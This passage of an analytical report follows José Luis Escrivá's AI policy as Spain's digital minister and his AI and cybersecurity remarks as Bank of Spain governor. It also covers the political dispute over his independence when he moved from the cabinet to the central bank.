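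Escrivá also wanted AESIA to be a "think and do tank" that would study where AI was heading, publish guides for the public and lead a debate about which decisions society should leave to machines. In January he had told Congress he hoped to make it "la inteligencia de la Inteligencia Artificial" (the intelligence of artificial intelligence). This was a lot to ask of an agency without a full staff, since the enforcement work alone had a tight timetable. The bans applied after six months, the rules for general-purpose models after twelve and most high-risk duties after twenty-four. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties.

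Escrivá described AESIA's role as that of a national market surveillance authority under the AI Act. Such authorities can demand documents from companies and order dangerous systems off the market. Fines for prohibited uses can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for other breaches and for small firms.

According to the slides, AESIA would evaluate ALIA, even though AESIA belonged to the ministry promoting ALIA. Escrivá knew this kind of arrangement from AIReF's ties to the finance ministry. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but an unfavourable report on ALIA would still have embarrassed the agency's own minister, so a favourable one would be less credible than one from another evaluator.

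### Who should set the limits

In January 2024 Escrivá announced a forum in which civil society would work out a consensus on the practical and ethical uses of AI and on its limits, and he invited members of parliament to join. By June he was describing much of this debate as AESIA's job, with developers, unions, employers, academics and small firms taking part.

That same month the government set up an international advisory council on AI, chaired by Manuel Castells, a sociologist and former universities minister under Sánchez. Its first meeting covered AI governance, the protection of minors and the future of AESIA. Its second took place eleven months later, under López. In May 2025 the other ten members included the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Carissa Véliz, and Niklas Lundblad, a policy expert at Google. The council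 was strong on ethics and social science but had fewer people who build today's most capable systems. Meeting only twice in a year, it could give the government little continuous advice on a technology that was changing monthly.

At the Spain–United States Forum in Santa Fe, New Mexico, at the end of May 2024, Escrivá called for minimum global standards on AI to avoid fragmented approaches and gaps in regulation. He thought bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the G20 should help, and he offered the AI Act and Spain's strategy as examples of good practice, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Escrivá advocates for a transparent and open AI* (2024).

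Common standards make sense because companies sell the same models in many countries, and a gap in one country's rules can affect the others. Agreeing on a minimum is difficult. Europe had just passed a detailed law, the United States had no equivalent, and none of the three bodies he named can force a government to adopt one. The ministry's account of the speech contains no specific standard he wanted everyone to accept.

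On the same trip he met the management of Cisco, Intel, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They discussed responsible AI, cloud storage, data centres and "technological sovereignty", roughly a country's ability to avoid depending on others for essential technology. Spain was asking for cooperation from some of the companies on which it was trying to depend less. These aims can be compatible, because a medium-sized country needs the companies' products while it builds alternatives. As governor, he talked about this dependence much more.

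### Credit scoring, and AI inside the Bank of Spain

Escrivá continued to speak about AI at the central bank. In his inaugural speech in September 2024, he described generative AI as hugely disruptive, partly because it can affect how institutions make decisions about people's lives. He gave the example of models that assess creditworthiness, which the AI Act classes as high-risk. He wanted the Bank to acquire new skills and to work with AESIA.

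It was a well-chosen example for a bank supervisor. A credit model estimates the probability p that an applicant will fail to repay. Suppose that a lender earns €5 on a loan when the customer repays and loses €60 when the customer doesn't. It breaks even when

5 × (1 − p) = 60 × p

which gives p = 5/65, or about 7.7%. An applicant with a true risk of 6% should get the loan. If the model has learned from past data that wrongly treat people from a certain neighbourhood as riskier, and puts the same applicant at 9%, the lender refuses. The applicant sees only the refusal, and with a complicated model the bank's own staff may be unable to explain it. The AI Act therefore requires, among other things, controls on the quality of data, technical documentation and human oversight.

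The partnership with AESIA also has a legal reason. The AI Act makes the financial supervisor responsible for high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services, unless a country decides otherwise. Without the partnership, the two bodies could both examine the same credit model, or each could leave it to the other.

The Bank also uses AI. In 2024 Escrivá mentioned the automation of repetitive tasks and neural networks for economic forecasting. On 6 March 2026 he opened DELTA, the Bank's Applied Technology Laboratory and Experimentation Department, in Barcelona. It develops and tests AI tools for economic analysis, supervision, internal processes and public information, and brings in people from several disciplines and departments. In his speech, *Inauguration of the Applied Technology Laboratory and Experimentation Department* (2026), he announced an agreement with the Barcelona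 Supercomputing Center, doctoral projects and joint work with other central banks. Two months later the Bank advertised in the state gazette for ten experts in AI and data science (Banco de España, 2026).

In the DELTA speech, he gave his fullest list of the problems AI raises for a public institution: transparency, explainability, bias, data protection, security and accountability. "We cannot adopt technology just because it is available or shows promise," he said, and he called ethics the laboratory's foundation. These are sound principles, but he gave no example of a use the Bank would refuse or a test a project must pass. He had been more specific about credit scoring, where the law already sets the tests.

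### Cyberattack and dependence

By the spring of 2026 Escrivá was talking more about the financial system as a whole. On 9 May, closing a forum on Latin America at Roda de Barà, in the province of Tarragona, he said that recent developments in AI "force us to reassess the robustness of our financial infrastructure and our cybersecurity". The remark is one sentence in *Capital flows, exchange rates, and geopolitics* (2026), a speech mostly about trade, money and trust in central banks. He did not name a particular system, but the timing suggests he had in mind Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic. PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026) describes regulators' concern about Mythos at the time and the fears it had raised of a new era of cyberattacks. European institutions also feared that their limited access to the model would put them at a disadvantage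 in defending themselves.

He developed the point on 19 June before Spain's banking associations. In *Discurso de apertura* (2026), he listed AI, dependence on technology suppliers and growing cyber threats among the things changing banks' operational risks, meaning losses from failures in systems, staff or processes. He argued that supervisors can't deal with many of these threats one bank at a time, because banks share infrastructure and suppliers. If ten banks use the same cloud provider, one successful attack can stop payments at all ten, however carefully each has protected its own systems. He therefore urged banks to cooperate on cybersecurity and responsible AI while competing for customers. This proposal is more practical than his 2024 call for global standards, because he was addressing the banks' own representatives and the Bank of Spain supervises those banks.

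Escrivá also sees dependence on suppliers as a political risk. At Roda de Barà he argued that a country can put pressure on others to the extent that it controls something critical that they can't easily replace. In *Las instituciones y el nuevo orden mundial* (2026), an article published in the newspaper *Expansión* on 27 May, he applied much the same reasoning to AI, semiconductors and cloud computing, where a few companies or countries hold most of the capacity. He wrote that this concentration is efficient but can leave everyone else vulnerable. He added that digital platforms can feed political polarisation, although technology can also improve people's access to information and public institutions.

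The same article shows how far his view of the economic benefits had moved. As minister he had told Congress that there was a "great consensus" that AI would raise productivity, and that it could add up to half a point to GDP over the next five years. If that figure is a total, it amounts to only about a tenth of a point a year, which is a modest claim. As governor he wrote that some studies find large gains for individuals, but that the effect on the whole economy is much harder to identify. He left open whether the change would be very large or gradual. As minister he was asking for €1.5 billion, which gave him reason to stress the consensus. His later view is more useful to forecasters, because a worker who finishes a report in half the time raises national output only if the time saved is used for something else of value.

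None of these speeches and articles mentions loss of control over advanced AI.

In October the Bank itself published a podcast episode, *Una brújula ética para la IA* (2026), on bias, transparency, privacy and human oversight. On 3 December it warned that geopolitics, AI and debt could trigger new risks when there was almost no room for manoeuvre, according to Europa Press' *Banco de España avisa de que geopolítica, IA y deuda pueden desatar* (2026).

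## The move from minister to governor and the dispute over independence

Escrivá was still digital minister when Sánchez chose him to run the Bank of Spain. No minister had gone straight from the cabinet to the governor's office since Spain's return to democracy. The opposition argued that a man who had helped make the government's economic policy could not judge it impartially.

### How Spain chooses a governor

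The Law of Autonomy, BOE's *Ley 13/1994, de 1 de junio, de Autonomía del Banco de España* (1994), sets the rules for appointing and removing the governor. The prime minister proposes a Spaniard with recognised competence in monetary or banking matters. The economy minister must then report on the candidate to a committee of Congress before the King makes the appointment. The committee does not vote, and the candidate does not have to appear. A governor serves a single six-year term. The government can remove a governor only for permanent incapacity, a serious breach of duty, an incompatible activity or prosecution for an intentional crime. The Bank's governing council must propose the removal, except in the case of prosecution.

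Governors who leave may not work in banking or the securities markets for two years, and they receive 80% of their salary during that time. The law sets no such waiting period for a minister who wants to become governor. Its drafters worried about the Bank's ties to the banks it supervises, and deliberately left the choice of governor to the government alone. They also gave the Bank full autonomy only in monetary policy, which the ECB has since taken over. The Bank's economic advice, the subject of most of the 2024 dispute, has weaker protection.

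By unwritten custom, the prime minister picked the governor and the main opposition party picked the deputy governor, which limited the government's power over these appointments. Legally, the governor proposes the deputy and the cabinet appoints them, so the custom works only when everyone cooperates, which had not always happened before 2024.

### From the vacancy to the appointment

Pablo Hernández de Cos's term as governor expired on 11 June 2024, under *Real Decreto 533/2024, de 10 de junio* (BOE, 2024). His deputy, Margarita Delgado, ran the Bank over the summer, but her term was due to end on 11 September. The government and the PP negotiated without reaching an agreement.

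The government and the PP later disagreed about why their talks had failed. Carlos Cuerpo, the economy minister, said the PP had tried to veto the government's choice of governor and then broken off the talks. The PP replied that it had vetoed nobody. Both statements could be true in a narrow sense if the PP refused to name a deputy to serve under Escrivá and the government counted this as a veto. The Basque Nationalist Party (PNV), whose votes Sánchez needed, said nobody had consulted it and that it had learned the candidate's name from the press.

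Cuerpo presented Escrivá to the economy committee on 4 September, in a session that lasted just over two hours. The King signed the appointment the next day (BOE, *Real Decreto 891/2024, de 5 de septiembre*, 2024), and Escrivá took office on 6 September, in time for the ECB Governing Council's meeting on 12 September.

### What the parties argued

Almost nobody at the hearing questioned Escrivá's qualifications. According to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados, Jaime de Olano of the PP said he would not dispute Escrivá's training. But he said "you cannot be minister in the morning and governor in the afternoon," even if it is legal. He objected that the Bank assesses the government's economic policy, so Escrivá would be judging policy he had helped make.

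De Olano gave two examples. The Bank had criticised Escrivá's pension reform, and he asked whether its next report would repeat the criticism or praise the reform. He also expected the Bank to comment on the 2025 budget, which Escrivá must have helped to prepare. The government did not present a 2025 budget, so that problem never arose. The pension problem was real, and the law has no rule for it. Its provisions on conflicts of interest deal mainly with assets and outside activities.

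Cuerpo answered that the Bank advises the government and does not audit it. He said that politicians who expect it to audit put pressure on its economists to reach negative conclusions. He was right about the Bank's legal role, but the conflict remains because an adviser can also have a stake in the advice.

Vox, the party to the right of the PP, said that Escrivá lacked independence because he had appeared at Socialist rallies and attacked other parties' economic ideas. Its spokesman read out the challenges listed in the Bank's annual report for 2023, including productivity, unemployment, public finances, housing and ageing, and said he would reconsider if the new governor treated them with the same independence in his own reports.

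Two parties that had supported Sánchez's investiture complained about the appointment procedure. The PNV thought it would be more democratic for a parliamentary majority to propose the governor. Sumar, the government's left-wing partner, considered Escrivá "more than prepared" but wanted to question him in person and to give Parliament more say. It also pointed out that the law uses the word "autonomy", not "independence", and requires the Bank to support the government's general economic policy. This omits the law's condition that price stability comes first. The EU treaties also forbid central bankers to take instructions from governments. Sumar worried more about the banks, since governors and senior officials often join the boards of companies they have supervised.

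Podemos and the Catalan party Esquerra Republicana expected his economics to be too orthodox, whereas the right expected him to be too loyal to the government. Podemos, which had sat in cabinet with him, saw him as a continuity candidate who might have cut pensions if parties to his left had not pressed him. Esquerra hoped he would act like the social security minister who had listened to its demands, but feared he would act like the central banker he had been earlier in his career. Both parties regarded the Bank's work as political.

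The PNV's spokeswoman warned that, without an agreement between the main parties, the opposition could use the governor's political background after the appointment to discredit whatever the Bank published. She did not think that political ties disqualified him, and said he had often shown independent judgment, even over deals her party had already reached with the government.

De Olano also recalled that in 2014 a Socialist spokesman had predicted Escrivá would be the PP's "butler" at AIReF. De Olano meant to show that the Socialists were inconsistent, but the story also supports the case for Escrivá's independence, because he took the PP's finance ministry to court the following year. The two appointments differ, as de Olano said, because in 2014 Escrivá had no political ties to the government that chose him.

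### The index of independence

Cuerpo's main evidence was an index developed by Davide Romelli, an economist at Trinity College Dublin, and used by the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. It rates central banks on 42 indicators in six areas. Cuerpo discussed three of them: governance, financial independence, and transparency with accountability. He said Spain does well on governance because the governor's term is longer than a parliament's and cannot be renewed, the grounds for dismissal are few and objective, the governor cannot hold another job, and the law requires technical competence. He placed Spain among the highest-rated countries but gave no score.

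These safeguards give a governor less reason to please the government, which cannot offer reappointment or easily dismiss the governor. But the index measures only laws. Spain would have received the same rating with Hernández de Cos or Escrivá as governor, so the rating does not show the effect of choosing a minister. De Olano made this point by asking whether, by that reasoning, the government could appoint Manuel Chaves or José Antonio Griñán, two former Socialist presidents of Andalusia involved in a corruption case.

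### How good were the precedents?

The government's other argument was that ministers often become central bankers. Cuerpo counted five national governors on the ECB Governing Council who had been ministers, four of whom had moved without a break, plus the ECB's president and vice-president. His count is correct if a few weeks do not count as a break:

| Member in September 2024 | Left ministerial office | Took up the post | Gap |
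|---|---|---|---|
| Yannis Stournaras, Greece | June 2014 | June 2014 | About 10 days |
| Mário Centeno, Portugal | June 2020 | July 2020 | 5 weeks |
| Edward Scicluna, Malta | November 2020 | January 2021 | About 5 weeks |
| Peter Kažimír, Slovakia | April 2019 | June 2019 | 7 weeks |
| Olli Rehn, Finland | December 2016 | July 2018 | 18 months |
| Luis de Guindos, ECB vice-president | March 2018 | June 2018 | Under 3 months |
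| Christine Lagarde, ECB president | 2011 | November 2019 | 8 years |

Pedro Casares, the Socialist spokesman, also put the total at seven, but he included the Dutch governor, Klaas Knot, who had been a finance ministry official but never a minister. Austria had chosen Martin Kocher, then its economy minister, to take over its central bank in 2025.

Seven of the council's 26 members were former ministers, so the practice was common, though most members had come by other routes. A gap of five weeks is too short to make anyone more independent, so the fact that Escrivá had no gap is a weak reason to treat him differently from Centeno or Stournaras. But the precedents do not show that the practice is wise, because each of those governors also had to assess policies he had recently defended.

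De Guindos's case was the most awkward for the PP, which had sent him from Rajoy's economy ministry to the ECB and praised his independence. De Olano replied that the ECB looks at the euro area as a whole and does not assess Spain's economic policy. His argument has some merit, and De Guindos also needed the support of other European governments, whereas Sánchez could choose Escrivá on his own. But the ECB has far more power over Spain than the Bank of Spain does. Sumar's spokesman recalled that in 2011 Jean-Claude Trichet, then the ECB's president, had written to the Spanish prime minister setting out the economic policies he should follow.

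The PP and Vox preferred to talk about Miguel Ángel Fernández Ordóñez, whom a Socialist government made governor in 2006 and who was in office when many of Spain's savings banks collapsed. He had been a secretary of state, one rank below minister, and had spent a few months on the Bank's governing council before his promotion, so he was close to the government, but less so than Escrivá. The collapse is much harder to blame on his background, because the property boom began in the late 1990s, years before he became governor, and regional politicians from both main parties helped run the savings banks. José Ramón Álvarez Rendueles had also gone from secretary of state to governor, in 1978, contrary to de Olano's claim that Fernández Ordóñez was the only precedent.

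De Olano said that only Franco had dared to make a minister governor. That is true of the past century or so if only ministers who moved directly are counted. Franco appointed his finance ministers Joaquín Benjumea in 1951 and Mariano Navarro Rubio in 1965. It is wrong if former ministers count. Luis Nicolau d'Olwer, economy minister in 1931, became governor under the Republic in 1936, and José María López de Letona, a former industry minister, did so in 1976, after Franco's death. More importantly, the comparison is unfair because Navarro Rubio had no independence to compromise. Franco had nationalised the Bank in 1962 and made it, in the words of the 1994 law's preamble, a "direct appendage of the government". Escrivá took over a bank whose independence the law protects, which limits what a friendly governor can do for the government but also means he has more independence to lose.

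### His first decisions

Escrivá proposed Soledad Núñez as deputy governor, and the cabinet appointed her on 10 September. She had joined the Bank in 1987 and had sat on its governing council and executive commission since 2018 (Banco de España, 2024). She had also worked in the prime minister's economic office and then headed the Treasury from 2005 to 2011, mostly under a Socialist government. She was a well-qualified insider, but the PP had no part in choosing her, and the Bank's two most senior officials had now both worked in Socialist administrations.

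The cabinet appointed Lucía Rodríguez and Jordi Pons to the governing council the same day. Rodríguez came from AIReF and had earlier advised the economy minister's office. Pons was a professor of economics in Barcelona who had spent fifteen years on the board of Catalonia's public audit office.

The appointment of Inés Calderón was less prominent but harder to defend. She had been Escrivá's communications director in both his ministries. In his first days as governor, the Bank created a directorate for institutional relations and transparency under Paloma Marín, one of its own officials, and made Calderón her second-in-command. New heads of institutions often bring a trusted press officer, but a governor accused of being too close to the government had good reason to choose someone else.

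### "Impartial institutions"

Escrivá gave his fullest reply to the critics in his inaugural speech on 24 September, *Ceremony of taking up of office* (Escrivá, 2024). He borrowed the term "impartial institutions" from the philosopher Daniel Innerarity. He argued that elected politicians delegate some powers because these need a longer view than an electoral cycle allows, or because they are technical or supervisory, and that those who receive them must stay within a narrow mandate and explain what they do. He also said that legal independence must be accompanied by conduct that makes it real. This is a better standard than the one Cuerpo had used in Congress, because it covers the governor's conduct as well as the law.

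At its first meeting under Escrivá, the Bank's governing council set up a working group to consider changes to the Law of Autonomy. He wanted the group to look for ways to strengthen the Bank's independence together with its transparency and accountability. The Bank can only suggest amendments, which Parliament would have to pass. An obvious change would be a waiting period for former ministers, but he did not mention one in the speech, and proposing it would have been awkward because he had himself moved from minister to governor.

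He also promised that the office evaluating the Bank's work would report directly to the governing council. This gives the evaluators more independence from the departments they examine, though less from the governor, who chairs the council.

### Pensions and the departures of senior economists

The pension question that de Olano had asked came up again in May 2025, when the Bank published its first annual report under Escrivá. Critics complained that the report contained little about pensions, although the Bank under Hernández de Cos had warned that the 2023 reform would leave a gap. Ángel Gavilán, the director general of economics, resigned shortly before publication. Spanish newspapers linked his resignation to disagreements over the report, while the Bank presented the resignation as his own decision.

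The Bank had a respectable reason to leave pensions alone, because AIReF had just carried out its first compulsory assessment of the reform. But the Bank comments on many subjects that other institutions also study. Escrivá could have dealt with his conflict of interest by leaving the subject to his deputy and publishing whatever the Bank's economists found. Saying little protected him from accusations of praising his own work, but it also spared him criticism from his own staff.

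Gavilán's successor, Galo Nuño, left in the summer of 2026, and the Bank reorganised its departments (Europa Press, *Banco de España reestructura su organigrama tras la salida de Galo Nuño*, 2026). García (2026) wrote of people fleeing and hand-picked appointments in *Revuelo en el Banco de España de Escrivá*, an article on the conservative site Libertad Digital. Part of that complaint concerned the economy ministry, which Escrivá does not run. Nuño's departure is not evidence of political interference, since senior economists also change jobs for ordinary reasons. Still, losing two heads of economics in little more than a year is a poor record for a governor who had called the quality of the Bank's staff one of its cornerstones.

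### Where he disagreed with the government

Escrivá has been more willing to criticise policies that were not his own. On 23 June 2026 he told Congress that Spain's unemployment protection system might not give people enough incentive to return to work, according to Bolsamania's *Escrivá sugiere revisar la cotización por desempleo* (2026). He asked for a review of those incentives and suggested cutting the 7.05% unemployment contribution, which is about twice the rate in comparable countries. On a monthly salary of €2,500 this comes to €176, most of it paid by the employer. A cut would make hiring cheaper, but it would take money from the fund that pays the benefits unless the government spent less on them or found other revenue.

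This was a real disagreement with a left-wing government, and it was closer to what Podemos had feared than to what the PP had feared. It also did him little personal harm, because the labour ministry was responsible for unemployment benefits when he was in the cabinet.

In October, six weeks before a general election, the Bank drew attention to high inflation, public debt and the difficulty of finding affordable housing, and again called for more housing supply. *Banco de España regaña al Gobierno* (García-Juez, 2026) presented this as a scolding for the government. Housing and public finances had both been on the list that Vox read out in 2024, so the Bank was still raising these problems, as it had under Hernández de Cos. The timing suggests that helping Sánchez was not Escrivá's main aim.

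### A new government

The PP won the election of 29 November 2026, according to Economía Digital's *Gobernará Feijóo* (2026), and its leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, began forming a cabinet. Escrivá's term runs until September 2030. The PP opposed his appointment, but the legal safeguards that the Socialists cited in his favour prevent the new government from removing him for having been Sánchez's minister.

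The appointment of Escrivá's predecessor, Hernández de Cos, was also disputed. Rajoy's government appointed him in its last days, and the state gazette published the decree the day before Congress voted Rajoy out. The Socialists protested, but by the time he left in 2024 they were thanking him for his work. When EU leaders chose Hernández de Cos as the next president of the ECB in November 2026 (García López, 2026, *España conquista el BCE*), Feijóo said he was surprised that Sánchez congratulated him after criticising him so much as governor (Europa Press, 2026, *Feijóo, sorprendido de que Sánchez felicite a De Cos*).

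Segovia (2026) reported in *El lío de Feijóo para elegir ministro de Economía* that Hernández de Cos had also been Feijóo's favourite for economy minister. Casares had mentioned similar rumours at the 2024 hearing, and argued that a governor who is thinking about his next job is more dangerous than one who is still thinking about his last. He had a point, although an offer made two years after a governor leaves is much less troubling than one made while he is in office. Even so, the PP would have found it difficult to explain why a former governor could join its cabinet when a minister could not join the Bank.

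The change of government exposes Escrivá to the opposite suspicion. If he criticises the PP's economic policy, its supporters can say that a former Socialist minister is attacking his opponents, which is what the PNV had warned about. His conflict of interest over pensions also remains. If the new government reopens the 2021 and 2023 reforms, the Bank will have to advise on replacing laws that its own governor wrote.
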